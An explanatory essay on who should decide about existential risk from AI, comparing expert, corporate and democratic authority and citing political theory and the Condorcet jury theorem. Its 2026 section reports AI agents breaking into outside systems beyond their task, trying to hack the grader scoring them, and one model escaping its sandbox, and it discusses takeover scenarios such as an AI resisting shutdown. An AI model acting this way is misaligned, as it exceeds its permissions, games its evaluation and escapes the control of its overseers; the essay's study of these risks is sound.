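# Deciding democratically about existential risk from AI

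## The risk, the disagreements and the democratic ideas involved

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI systems cause human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's power over its own future. Specialists disagree about how likely this is. Even if they agreed on a probability, someone would still have to decide whether it was low enough, given AI's possible benefits in medicine or wealth, and others would want to know who had given that person the authority to decide. Both questions are political as well as technical. In a democratic approach, the people who have to live with the decision make it, whether by voting directly, electing representatives or choosing a sample of themselves to study it.

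Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims that its makers or the public intend. A misaligned AI is one whose aims conflict with the intended ones.

### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh follows Toby Ord in defining existential risk as the risk of human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. She notes that Nick Bostrom's definition is wider and covers all intelligent life that originates on Earth. Under his definition, it is less obvious whether a future in which machines flourish and people do not would count as an existential catastrophe.

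The word "risk" is also ambiguous. Kasirzadeh lists four uses: an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequences. To illustrate the last, she imagines a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice 1% of the time, with an average liability claim of $500,000. The expected cost is 0.01 × $500,000, or $5,000 per consultation. Someone who calls the risk from AI small may mean its probability, while their listener takes "risk" to mean that probability multiplied by eight billion lives.

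Most people imagine the catastrophe happening all at once. Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis, and the case for it often relies on two claims. According to the orthogonality thesis, any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not have a humane one. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, are useful for very different final goals. Bostrom's best-known thought experiment combines the two claims by imagining a superintelligence (an AI that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field) whose only goal is to make paperclips. Even without malice, it would have reason to stop people from turning it off and to treat all matter, including human bodies, as raw material. Ord includes suddenness in his definition of an existential catastrophe,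 which he describes as "a single decisive event".

Kasirzadeh's alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which AI causes many smaller harms, such as manipulation, disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses. None of these is close to existential alone, but they interact. People who no longer trust what they read also trust their institutions less, and weakened institutions cope badly with the next attack or wave of unemployment. Eventually society's systems become so fragile that a modest shock sets off failures that spread from one to the next, and society does not recover.

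Kasirzadeh thinks this picture can reconcile researchers who worry about extinction with those who worry about present harms, since present harms may be stages on the way to extinction. But it is harder to use than the decisive picture. Almost any harm could count as a stage, and she leaves the setting of critical thresholds to other work, so a government would struggle to know when to be alarmed. She also expects democratic institutions to be among the systems that weaken, so the body supposed to decide about the risk could be losing its ability to decide while it waits for clearer evidence.

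### What happened in 2026

For a long time, people explored these risks mostly through thought experiments. That changed with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. In July 2026, a swarm of agents that OpenAI was testing broke into outside systems without being asked to, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. The attack hurt no one and did minimal economic damage. Anderson Morris reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development* that Anthropic's own Claude models also entered the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests, and that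 Anthropic revealed a further case in September.

People disagree about how much this incident shows. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, just as misaligned, could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked machines, but this is one executive's extrapolation. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, says the July episode followed almost the same arc as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. The decisive hypothesis depends most on those two features, so the incident is good evidence that agents can coordinate and go beyond their task, but much weaker evidence that they would go on to seize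 power.

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for concern, the July incident and recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. He asked for a slower pace, but not a halt to training, and proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He also wrote that society "must have a say" and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation. The essay links to an employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which has nearly the same title.

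The replies came quickly but had little substance. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed about pacing and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that Amodei was right. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) recounts that OpenAI did stop training its models for a time later that month, after one of them escaped its sandbox (an isolated test environment) and reached the internet.

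The warnings continued through November. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but repeated that the industry should slow down, and he outlined principles for legislation. Anthropic had put off training its next model until at least January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Also on 30 November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable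 superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Critics responded within days. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi calls even the best practice that Anthropic holds up as a model for the industry "woefully inadequate". A more cynical post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, so outsiders cannot confirm the delay.

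Governments move more slowly than the companies. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who needs a whole day to say hello. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that American legislation has largely stalled, but that this could change when the Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. If the companies are even roughly right about their own speed, many decisions about the risk will be made in the next year or two, whether or not the public takes part.

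### Who disagrees with whom

Experts disagree about the risk from AI even when they want the same policy. Christiano and Amodei both want to slow down AI development. Christiano thinks the odds of an AI takeover would be roughly even if people built AI as fast as they could, and that the risk stays exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. Amodei writes of the risks that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". They disagree mainly about how much care and skill can reduce the risk, and perhaps also about whether anyone will make the right choices.

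An older disagreement surfaced in March 2023, when an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months. Over 30,000 people signed it, but other researchers objected that it neglected harms AI was already causing. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces much of this disagreement to the factual question of whether it will become possible to build autonomous agents that nobody can control. One side expected that it would, while the other thought the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. The 2026 incidents make the second view harder to defend, though OpenAI's agents were far from uncontrollable. Bristow and his co-authors also warn against sorting everyone into two camps, since both sides want regulation and have little faith in the companies.

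Disagreements between experts and the public are often about how much risk to accept. If, as Amodei says, careful work makes the danger very small, an engineer who expects AI to cure most major diseases may find that danger acceptable. A bus driver who never asked for the technology may refuse any risk to her children's lives, without misunderstanding any of the facts. A risk threshold expresses the acceptable level of risk as a number, the probability of a stated harm above which an activity may not go ahead. Experts can estimate whether an activity exceeds the threshold, but they cannot determine from their expertise alone where to set it. Specialists may also be alarmed while the public is indifferent. One commentator whom Stanton quotes concluded from the midterm elections that voters are "unhappy about AI", but a voter can be unhappy about jobs or data centres without ever thinking about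 extinction.

Citizens also disagree with each other, mostly because their values differ. Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, collected a good sample of their views in late November, after Meta's chief AI officer had warned that people could lose control of superintelligence. The statistician Will Fithian wanted to stop training new frontier models at once and negotiate a deal with China. Enthusiasts spoke of cured diseases and an end to scarcity. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein dismissed superintelligence altogether: "The risk isn’t the software. It’s the technofascists." Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, similarly objects that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons.

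Some of the disagreement is about facts, and better evidence might settle it, but a good part would remain. Bristow and his colleagues describe researchers on one side as mainly utilitarian, concerned with the greatest number of people, including future generations, and those on the other as giving priority to people who are badly off now. Ordinary citizens are divided in much the same way.

Senator Bernie Sanders, in the same Common Dreams article, came close to the precautionary principle, the rule that a plausible enough threat of grave harm justifies restraint even without proof. If leading scientists fear a catastrophe, he asked, "shouldn't we do everything in our power to prevent it?" But restraint also has victims, such as people who die before a delayed cure arrives. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

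Humans may also disagree with AI systems, in two quite different situations. In one, the AI only advises. For example, a government might ask a reliable, well-aligned system whether to extend a ban on large training runs. The system recommends lifting the ban on the grounds that new medicines would save more lives than the ban protects, but the voters keep it. Humans are still in control here, and the difficulty is deciding how much weight the advice deserves, since the system may well have its facts right.

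In the other situation, the AI acts on aims that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did on a small scale in July. The public could then lose its ability to refuse, and arguments about how much weight to give advice don't help. Advice can also be hard to separate from control, because it can manipulate. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024), in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, reviewed trials in which messages written by GPT-3, now a very old model, raised Americans' support for policies such as a smoking ban by about 2 to 4%. Good alignment may not remove the worry. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI holds that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control.

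### Ideas of democracy

Summerfield and his co-authors define democracy as a system in which the people, rather than monarchs or oligarchs, hold political power. This definition leaves open what the people should do with that power, and political theorists have given at least three answers that are relevant to AI.

On the aggregative view, citizens arrive with preferences and a democratic procedure adds them up fairly. Everyone counts once, and nobody has to justify a vote. This has advantages for a subject as technical as AI, because it does not give extra influence to the most persuasive speakers. It also produces an answer by a known date. But it takes opinions as they are, so a vote cast after a month of reading counts the same as a guess, and many people may be guessing about a danger that no one has lived through.

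Deliberative democracy is the view that collective decisions should follow an exchange of reasons among equals, not just a vote. Its supporters expect people to change their minds when they hear evidence and have to answer objections. The best-known device is the citizens' assembly, whose members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations or decisions. They are chosen by lot, a method called sortition, usually so that they mirror the population. Fithian appeals to this tradition when he asks society to "deliberate broadly about how to proceed". Summerfield and his colleagues note that large in-person meetings take a lot of time and money, and that people debating face to face sometimes care more about winning than about reaching an outcome that others can accept. A further problem with AI is that many of the best-informed witnesses work for the companies under discussion.

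Agonistic democracy is the view that democracy should keep conflict open and not aim at consensus. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe, its best-known defender, argues that an apparent consensus usually hides somebody's defeat, and that a healthy democracy turns enemies into adversaries who accept each other's right to keep fighting. On this view, the argument about AI is partly a struggle over power. Fithian's other demand, that it is time "for democratic government, not Big Tech, to set the agenda", fits this view. Existential risk is a hard case for agonists, however, because they offer the losing side a chance to contest the decision again, and extinction would remove that chance. That might incline them towards restraint, since a later majority can lift a ban. Amodei would reply that a pause could let an authoritarian state build powerful AI first, which might be just as hard to undo.

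All three views are partly theories of legitimacy, the quality that gives people subject to a decision reason to accept it even when they disagree with it. A decision can be right without being legitimate. Anthropic's 14-day wait may be an excellent rule, but, as Tech Trenches complains, the company alone decides which research must wait and which counts as exempt safety work. People who would bear the consequences of a mistake have no vote. Outside evaluators, whom Anthropic accepted in October, can usefully check that it keeps its promises, but they do not give anyone a vote either. If an elected legislature passed the same 14-day wait after an open debate, opponents would at least have had a say and could campaign to change the rule.

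The main rival to these democratic ideas is epistocracy, which means rule by those who know most, or giving their judgement more weight than other people's. John Stuart Mill proposed a mild version in the nineteenth century, with extra votes for the educated. Epistocracy is appealing for AI because few people have the relevant knowledge and a mistake could be irreversible. Some proposals that sound democratic contain traces of it. Altman wants society to decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence, but NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's suggested yardstick for the limits relies on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. Few voters could interpret a perplexity score, so in practice specialists would make many of the decisions about where the limits apply. An epistocrat may see nothing wrong with that, but would still have to say which specialists should decide,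 since Christiano and Amodei both know the subject extremely well and disagree about how safe careful development can be.

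## Who should decide: experts, companies or the public

Suppose a company needs permission to train an AI system far more capable than any existing one. Whoever decides must answer several different kinds of questions, and a person may be well qualified to answer one kind but have no special standing on the others.

### Taking the decision apart

Some of the questions are factual, such as how likely people are to lose control of the system, whether testers would notice the danger in time, and whether a rival will go ahead if this company holds back. The evidence may be poor, but these questions have right and wrong answers, and someone who has studied the subject for ten years is more likely to get them right. Other questions are about values, above all how much risk is worth taking for how much benefit. There is also the question of who has the authority to impose a risk on people who never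 agreed to it, and the answer is not obvious even if the risk is tiny and well worth taking.

According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), many experts think there is around a 10% chance that future advances in AI will cause human extinction. People who accept this estimate may still disagree about whether to take the risk, and none of them has an obvious right to decide for the others.

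The same document describes a statement that tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025. The statement calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". The signatories thus left the factual question to scientists and the question of authority to the public. The value question remains implicit in the word "safely", because nobody can call a system safe without first deciding how much risk is acceptable.

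The split between estimating the risk and deciding whether to accept it is useful, but it can't be complete. "Loss of control" needs a definition before anyone can estimate its probability. For example, AI systems might run the economy well, and people might be able in principle to take it back but never do so. Some people would call that a catastrophe and others would see it as a welcome release from work, so their estimates would differ. The standard of proof also depends on values, because an assessor who fears a missed catastrophe more than a false alarm will issue a warning on weaker evidence. And the risk depends partly on the decision itself. A system may be less dangerous if the permit requires a year of testing than if it requires a week, so an expert can't give one probability for "training the system" without knowing the conditions.

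The question of who should decide is partly factual, since one argument for letting experts decide is that they would make better decisions. Because the categories overlap in this way, sorting questions into fact, value and authority is mostly useful for catching mistakes. For example, if a panel reports that a system is "acceptably safe" without stating the probability of harm or the level it considers acceptable, it has probably presented a value judgement as a finding.

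### The values inside expert advice

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object to the obvious proposal to give specialists the factual questions and leave the rest to politics. They argue that values have already entered the analysis by the time the specialists report. Both worked at university institutes that study existential risk when they circulated a first version in 2021, so the criticism came from inside the field.

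Cremer and Kemp criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines three beliefs. Transhumanists see value in creating enhanced, posthuman forms of life. Total utilitarians think an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, no matter who enjoys it. Strong longtermists hold that, at least in some situations, people ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the very distant future. Together, these beliefs make an unrealised technological future look enormously valuable, and Cremer and Kemp find that the field's most influential definitions incorporate them. In one of Nick Bostrom's accounts, an existential catastrophe is a failure to reach and keep "technological maturity". That definition covers a nuclear war that kills everyone, but also a billion years of peaceful, equal and sustainable life without much new technology.

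Under Bostrom's definition, a permanent ban on advanced AI could itself be an existential catastrophe, so an adviser on the training permit who sincerely wanted to minimise existential risk might recommend building the system. A citizen who heard this advice would probably take "existential risk" to mean the risk of people dying.

Cremer and Kemp argue that even Toby Ord's more neutral-sounding definition, which refers only to humanity's potential, requires somebody to say what that potential is before anyone can list the threats to it. Ord wants to leave that question to a "Long Reflection", a patient worldwide discussion that would begin once humanity was safe. They consider this circular, since people can't know they are safe until they know what they are protecting. They also note that Ord ranked AI as the largest risk of the coming century, yet recommended research into aligned AI rather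 than delaying AI, stopping it or putting it under democratic control. They think this choice reflects a vision of the future that requires advanced AI.

Cremer and Kemp also complain that the people in the field do not resemble the people they hope to protect. In one survey they cite, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% were men. The main research centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and billionaires pay for much of the work. The transhumanist survey is old and covered enthusiasts rather than risk researchers, so it is weak evidence of who advises governments now. Cremer and Kemp concede that an unrepresentative view may be correct, but they worry about relying on one such view alone when nobody can be sure which moral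 theory is right.

They give three reasons for democratic control. First, the future of the species is a shared project, so excluding anyone's views from it requires a compelling argument. Second, they claim that diverse groups reason better than narrow groups of more able people. Third, ordinary voters act as a fail-safe, because they are unlikely to accept a plan that sacrifices a billion living people for a slightly better chance of an intergalactic utopia.

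The history of emergencies supports the fail-safe argument. Cremer and Kemp describe a "stomp reflex", in which governments respond to a threat by seizing exceptional powers. They cite a study of natural disasters that found higher death tolls where the executive used more emergency provisions, even after the researchers controlled for the disaster's severity. Fear of nuclear war led the United States to give the president sole authority to order a launch. An expert body that could declare an AI emergency might end up serving whoever held power at the time.

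Still, the argument about definitions is weaker when the danger is extinction, which Cremer and Kemp accept almost everyone wants to avoid. A parent can fear for her children after the July 2026 attack without having a theory about posthumans. The values in the definition matter more when people have to choose between tolerable futures, for example between slower medical progress and permanent dependence on machines.

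### Why uncertainty might call for a vote

Steingrüber and Baum (2025) make a more philosophical argument in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* about who should choose the rules that an AI system follows. Experts in ethics choose them under an epistocratic approach, while the people the rules affect choose them under a democratic one.

Reasonable people disagree about what is right and wrong, whether moral questions have a single correct answer, and how anyone could find it. If someone could prove that a rule was correct, the proof would justify imposing it. Nobody can, which leaves what Steingrüber and Baum call a justificatory gap. The democratic proposal is to fill this gap politically, by giving everyone who will live under the rule a say in it.

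There are both instrumental and non-instrumental reasons to give the public a say rather than leave decisions to experts. The instrumental reasons concern results. People may know better than an ethicist what is good for them, and a profession may have biases that harm groups outside it. The non-instrumental reasons hold even if experts would get better results, because ruling people without their say may still wrong them. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) observes that a record of better policies does not by itself establish a right to govern.

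Steingrüber and Baum think the best non-instrumental argument for deciding democratically is about coercion. Its supporters must show that an AI's rules can coerce its users, that this coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic procedure would justify it, and that experts could not remove the coercion in some other way. If your AI assistant refuses to buy meat but you can walk to a shop or switch to another assistant, nobody has coerced you, any more than a vegan supermarket coerces its customers. An epistocrat, who favors rule by experts, can therefore answer this argument by keeping plenty of differently aligned systems on the market.

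That answer doesn't work for the training permit. The shopping assistant was harmless because users could switch to another, but nobody can escape the risk from a dangerous system by switching companies. Someone arguing for democratic control would have to adapt the argument, since exposing someone to a risk is not the same wrong as coercing her. Though shaky for shopping assistants, the argument is much stronger for extinction risk.

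The epistocrat can also reply that decision rules exist for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Under one of them, "maximise expected choiceworthiness", an adviser gives each theory a probability, multiplies it by how good or bad an option is according to that theory, and adds up the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she is 90% confident in a view on which training the system is worth −10, and gives the other 10% to a view on which it is worth +1,000 because it brings vast future populations closer. The sum is 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 1,000 = 91, so under this rule she should approve the training, although she thinks it is probably wrong. Cremer and Kemp note that such methods tend to favour total utilitarianism once someone assumes a large enough future population. If citizens were split 90 to 10 between the same two views, a majority vote would refuse the permit, though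 it would also ignore how strongly each side felt.

Deciding democratically also has problems. Any voting procedure rests on moral assumptions that someone may reasonably reject, such as the equality of voters. People may also agree on too little to guide policy. Nearly everyone can agree that extinction is bad, but a regulator must still decide whether to allow a 1-in-10,000 chance of it. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that each approach may be inadequate on its own, and they lean towards a mixture of expert judgement and public participation, with safeguards against AI monopolies.

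### Whether to build it at all

At present, companies mostly decide, rather than experts or the public. In *AGI and Democracy*, an essay for Harvard's Ash Center, Lazar and Pascal (2023) write that a few people at very few companies are choosing whether to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as a system that performs any human cognitive function at least as well as the median human.

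One argument for letting companies decide is that they know their own systems better than anyone else and can stop a training run within hours. Free societies also normally let firms develop products without asking voters first. But Lazar and Pascal think that investors with tens of billions of dollars at stake will set the agenda of even a conscientious company, whatever its corporate structure. They point to OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when a board with a public-interest mission dismissed Sam Altman and he returned within days.

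Google's attempt at outside oversight also failed. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, the blogger Andy Masley quotes an interview in which Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, describes spending two years setting up an outside ethics board with nine members and no legal power to block anything. Critics campaigned against the appointment of the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Members resigned, and the board collapsed within a week. Suleyman says that Google's parent company then lost interest in a larger plan to make DeepMind legally answerable to wider interests. He is not a neutral witness, but nobody disputes that the company could drop the board when it became a nuisance. The critics share some of the blame, since a board that represented the public would have to include people they found offensive.

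Publishing the company's reasoning doesn't solve the problem either. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) examines the document in which Anthropic explains what its Claude models should value, and grants that the company thought hard about it. But a company can be transparent about its principles without anyone having authorised it to choose them. Anthropic's researchers once had members of the public draft a set of principles, which emphasised objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more than the company's version did. So public participation is feasible and changes the outcome, but the company still decides when to ask and what to do with the answer.

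Lazar and Pascal distinguish democratic inputs from democratic control. Whoever accepts inputs has already set the agenda. A company, for example, may consult thousands of people about how its model should discuss abortion without ever asking them whether it should build the next one. They want that question put to the public before anyone debates guardrails, and they cite human cloning to show that societies can decline a technology. If the public did say yes, Lazar and Pascal would want strong oversight and a publicly funded alternative to the private laboratories.

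The claim that private pursuit of AGI is "self-evidently undemocratic" needs more support. No electorate voted on electricity or the internet, and a legislature that knowingly leaves an industry alone has made a kind of decision. Cloning is also an easy case for public control, because few firms stood to earn much from copying people. But inaction is weak evidence of consent when most legislators have never debated the question. In practice, companies are still in charge if a consultation offers many versions of the product but no option to refuse it.

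### The case against requiring democracy

In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons use the high stakes to argue against democracy. They start from a thought experiment by John Rawls, an influential twentieth-century liberal philosopher. Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice in an "original position", behind a veil of ignorance that hides their wealth, talents, religion and even their generation. He thought these people would insist on equal political liberty, including an equal vote.

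Porter and Gibbons reply that people behind the veil of ignorance, who might belong to any generation, would badly want earlier generations to have prevented extinction. If it is doubtful that democracy is always the best way to prevent it, these people have a reason not to make democracy compulsory. Porter and Gibbons base this doubt on what they call three pathologies.

Voters are ignorant about policy, which is rational because learning about it takes time and one vote almost never changes an election. Politicians then court them with popular but harmful policies. Voters are also irrational about politics, because careful thinking takes effort and brings the individual voter almost no benefit, and a partisan who moderates her views may lose friends. Elected politicians are short-sighted because they gain from visible benefits before the next election, while some of the harm falls on people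 too young to vote or not yet born.

Instead of requiring democracy, Porter and Gibbons propose "political experimentalism", which would let societies try some non-democratic systems and compare the results. One society might reduce the influence of ignorant voters, and another might replace elections with lotteries. They do not want a dictatorship, and the systems they would permit must keep the rest of Rawls's principles, including freedom of conscience and fair equality of opportunity. They compare democracy to a racehorse with three legs in casts. The other horses may be in worse shape, but a gambler who hasn't seen them has reason to doubt that this one will win every race.

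Porter and Gibbons do not claim that any particular system would beat democracy, or that existential risk outweighs every other reason for an equal vote. But a premise this modest supports much more than their conclusion, since one can also doubt that free speech or freedom of religion always minimises existential risk. Near the end, they admit that if other liberal requirements got in the way, there might be reason to drop those too. The rights that make their proposal look safe would then last only until someone raised a similar doubt about them.

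The diagnosis also fits AI less well than it fits some other risks. Porter and Gibbons describe most existential risks as remote, improbable and complex. The risk from AI is certainly complex, but it is not improbable if the experts who put it at 10% are even close, and it is not remote if Dario Amodei's fears about the next year are reasonable. A politician who expects a disaster before the next election has a selfish reason to prevent it. Short-termism could still do damage, because AI's economic benefits may also arrive before the election, but it is a milder problem than it would be for an asteroid due in a million years, and a less serious one than ignorance.

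Constitutional experiments are slow. Nobody would be left to learn from an extinction, so a society would have to judge its new system by how it handled lesser problems, such as pandemics, perhaps over decades. If one group received extra votes during the experiment, it would have a strong incentive to declare it a success.

Part of the dispute is only about what "democracy" means. Porter and Gibbons define it as equal and universal suffrage, so they count a legislature chosen by lot as a non-democratic experiment. Cremer and Kemp define it as equal decision-making power among a diverse many, who deliberate and then vote, and they would welcome such a legislature. Porter and Gibbons consider six reforms meant to make democracies plan further ahead, including youth quotas and guardians for future generations, and suspect that randomly selected chambers would do the most to counter ignorance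 and irrationality. Their main objections are that such chambers would have little power and that chambers which screened out the least competent might do better still. Critics and defenders of democracy thus both see value in citizens' assemblies, but disagree about screening members for competence.

### Can an ill-informed majority be right?

Democrats have a mathematical answer to the charge of ignorance. It goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Take a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and suppose that each voter has the same probability *p* of choosing it, independently of the others. With three voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right if all three are (0.55³, or about 17%) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or about 41%). That makes 57%, slightly better than one voter alone. For an odd number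 *n* of voters, one adds up the chances of every possible winning majority:

P(correct majority) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

Here *k* is the number of voters who are right, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. If each of 101 voters has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 equally accurate voters, it is right about 99.9% of the time.

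The same arithmetic works in reverse. If each voter is right only 45% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 16% of the time, and a larger electorate does even worse. The result therefore depends on whether voters are right more or less than half the time. Porter and Gibbons think it is often less, and cite evidence that voters make systematic mistakes about economics. Nobody knows how often voters are right about AI, because there is no list of correct answers to check them against.

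Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist political philosophy*, observe that the difficulty of such questions can count for or against rule by experts. Ordinary people may lack the competence that the theorem requires, which would favour experts. Or the future may be so hard to predict that experts are not much better than anyone else, in which case a large and varied crowd is the better choice. They say the same of a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which also holds only if everyone in the group is competent enough. Cremer and Kemp rely on that theorem for their claim about diverse groups.

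Independence is just as important, and easier to overlook. Suppose some of the 101 voters copy the same newspaper, which is also right 55% of the time. Each voter is as reliable as before, but the majority's accuracy falls quickly as more of them copy.

| How the 101 voters reach their opinions (each is right 55% of the time) | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| All judge independently | about 84% |
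| 10 copy the same newspaper | about 75% |
| 20 copy the same newspaper | about 59% |
| 51 or more copy the same newspaper | 55% |
| Nobody copies, but all rely on shared evidence that misleads them a third of the time | about 67% |

Once 51 people copy the newspaper, its position wins every vote, however the other 50 people vote. In the last row, the voters share evidence that is good in two cases out of three, when each voter is right 65% of the time, and misleading in the rest, when each is right only 35% of the time. Each voter is still right 55% of the time on average. But nearly every majority is wrong when the evidence is misleading, so even a million extra voters would not raise the majority's chance of being right above 67%.

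Much of what people know about frontier AI comes from a few companies, so voters' errors about it are probably linked. If those companies overlook a danger or keep quiet about it, most voters will misjudge it in the same way. Higher turnout won't correct this, but better and more varied evidence would.

Steingrüber and Baum point out that epistocrats can also apply the Condorcet jury theorem to an electorate of experts. Eleven independent experts who are each right 70% of the time would produce a correct majority about 92% of the time. Matching them would take about 200 independent citizens who are each right 55% of the time. But experts are rarely independent, because they read the same papers and often work for the same laboratories or depend on the same donors. If all eleven follow one company's test results, the group is no more accurate than a single expert who is right 70% of the time.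 Cremer and Kemp's criticism that the field is narrow therefore concerns accuracy as well as fairness.

The theorem also applies only if a correct answer exists. That assumption is reasonable for "Will this system resist being switched off?" but doubtful for "Is the benefit worth the risk?". Democrats often defend voting on the ground that moral questions may have no objective answer, and Steingrüber and Baum point out that they can't then also claim that voting is good at finding one. Condorcet's result can support a public role in the factual part of the decision, under conditions that may not hold. It doesn't support majority rule over values, which has to be justified by fairness or by the fact that people can't opt out of the risk.

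### Whether non-democracies do better

The records of actual governments provide another kind of evidence. Cremer and Kemp credit democracies with preventing famines and making war less likely. The finding about war is solid mainly for wars between two democracies, and whether democracies fight less overall is much more disputed. Barrett and Schmidt add that democracies have better records on human rights, health and education. Existing authoritarian governments have a poor environmental record, as even writers who favour more authoritarian climate policy often admit. Barrett and Schmidt know of only one systematic attempt to measure how well governments pursue long-run goals, and it found a strong positive correlation with democracy.

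Wealth may explain much of such a correlation. Porter and Gibbons suspect that the benefits come from liberal institutions, such as independent courts and open markets, rather than from voting. They also cite Stefan Wurster's finding that democracies do better only on environmental problems that are local or technically easy, which AI is not. Their main reply is that democracies' advantage over today's dictatorships proves little about how they would compare with a liberal system without equal votes, which nobody has yet tried.

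That is true, but it offers only a possibility, with no track record. A government that must decide about a training permit next year has mostly authoritarian alternatives to democracy, and the evidence gives no reason to prefer them. Barrett and Schmidt also warn that a state that declares a permanent emergency may lock in its own power and values for a very long time, possibly with the help of AI surveillance. That outcome could itself be an existential catastrophe.

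### What a majority may not decide

Masley fears that voters will be too controlling, whereas the critics so far fear that they will be careless. He calls himself almost a religious zealot for liberal democracy, but he distinguishes a pluralist version, in which people with different values control their government without crushing each other, from a homogenizing one, in which the majority discovers the true values and imposes them on everyone. If a town voted on everything anyone built there, and 80% of its residents were Catholic and 10% were Muslim, a mosque would probably never be built.

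He sees the same impulse in arguments about AI. Opponents of data centres say that nobody wants them, although about a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots daily. If a quarter of the population likes a product, half hates it and the rest don't care, a free society does not normally ban it. He also does not want a vote on what chatbots say. He notes that more Americans have a favourable than an unfavourable opinion of Jefferson Davis, the president of the slaveholding Confederacy, and he is glad that the main AI models contradict the favourable view.

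These arguments count much more against majority control of chatbots than against majority control of the training permit, as Masley says. He thinks the public has a democratic claim to limit existential risks it never agreed to, just as it may decide whether the neighbours can own nuclear weapons. A neighbour with a nuclear weapon limits other people's freedom to live as they like, unlike one who prays in a mosque or talks to a chatbot.

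The line between preventing harm to everyone and banning what a majority dislikes is harder to hold in practice. Masley warns that people who dislike a product will often claim that it harms everyone in order to justify banning it. A ban on large training runs would also deprive the minority who want better models, including some who are ill. The majority therefore owes that minority evidence that the danger is real, so the decision again depends on the factual questions it started with. A vote to forbid a model because it is vulgar, or because its customers are annoying, would suggest that the majority had gone beyond preventing harm to everyone.

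### Which public?

"The public" usually means the voters of one country, which is a strange choice for AI because the risk crosses borders. If an American company trains a system that might cause extinction, Kenyans bear the risk but have no vote in American elections. Political theorists commonly use two tests for who should have a say in a decision, one including everyone whose interests it affects and the other everyone it binds or coerces. Extinction would affect every person alive, so by the first test even a perfect referendum in the United States would leave out most of the people who should have a say.

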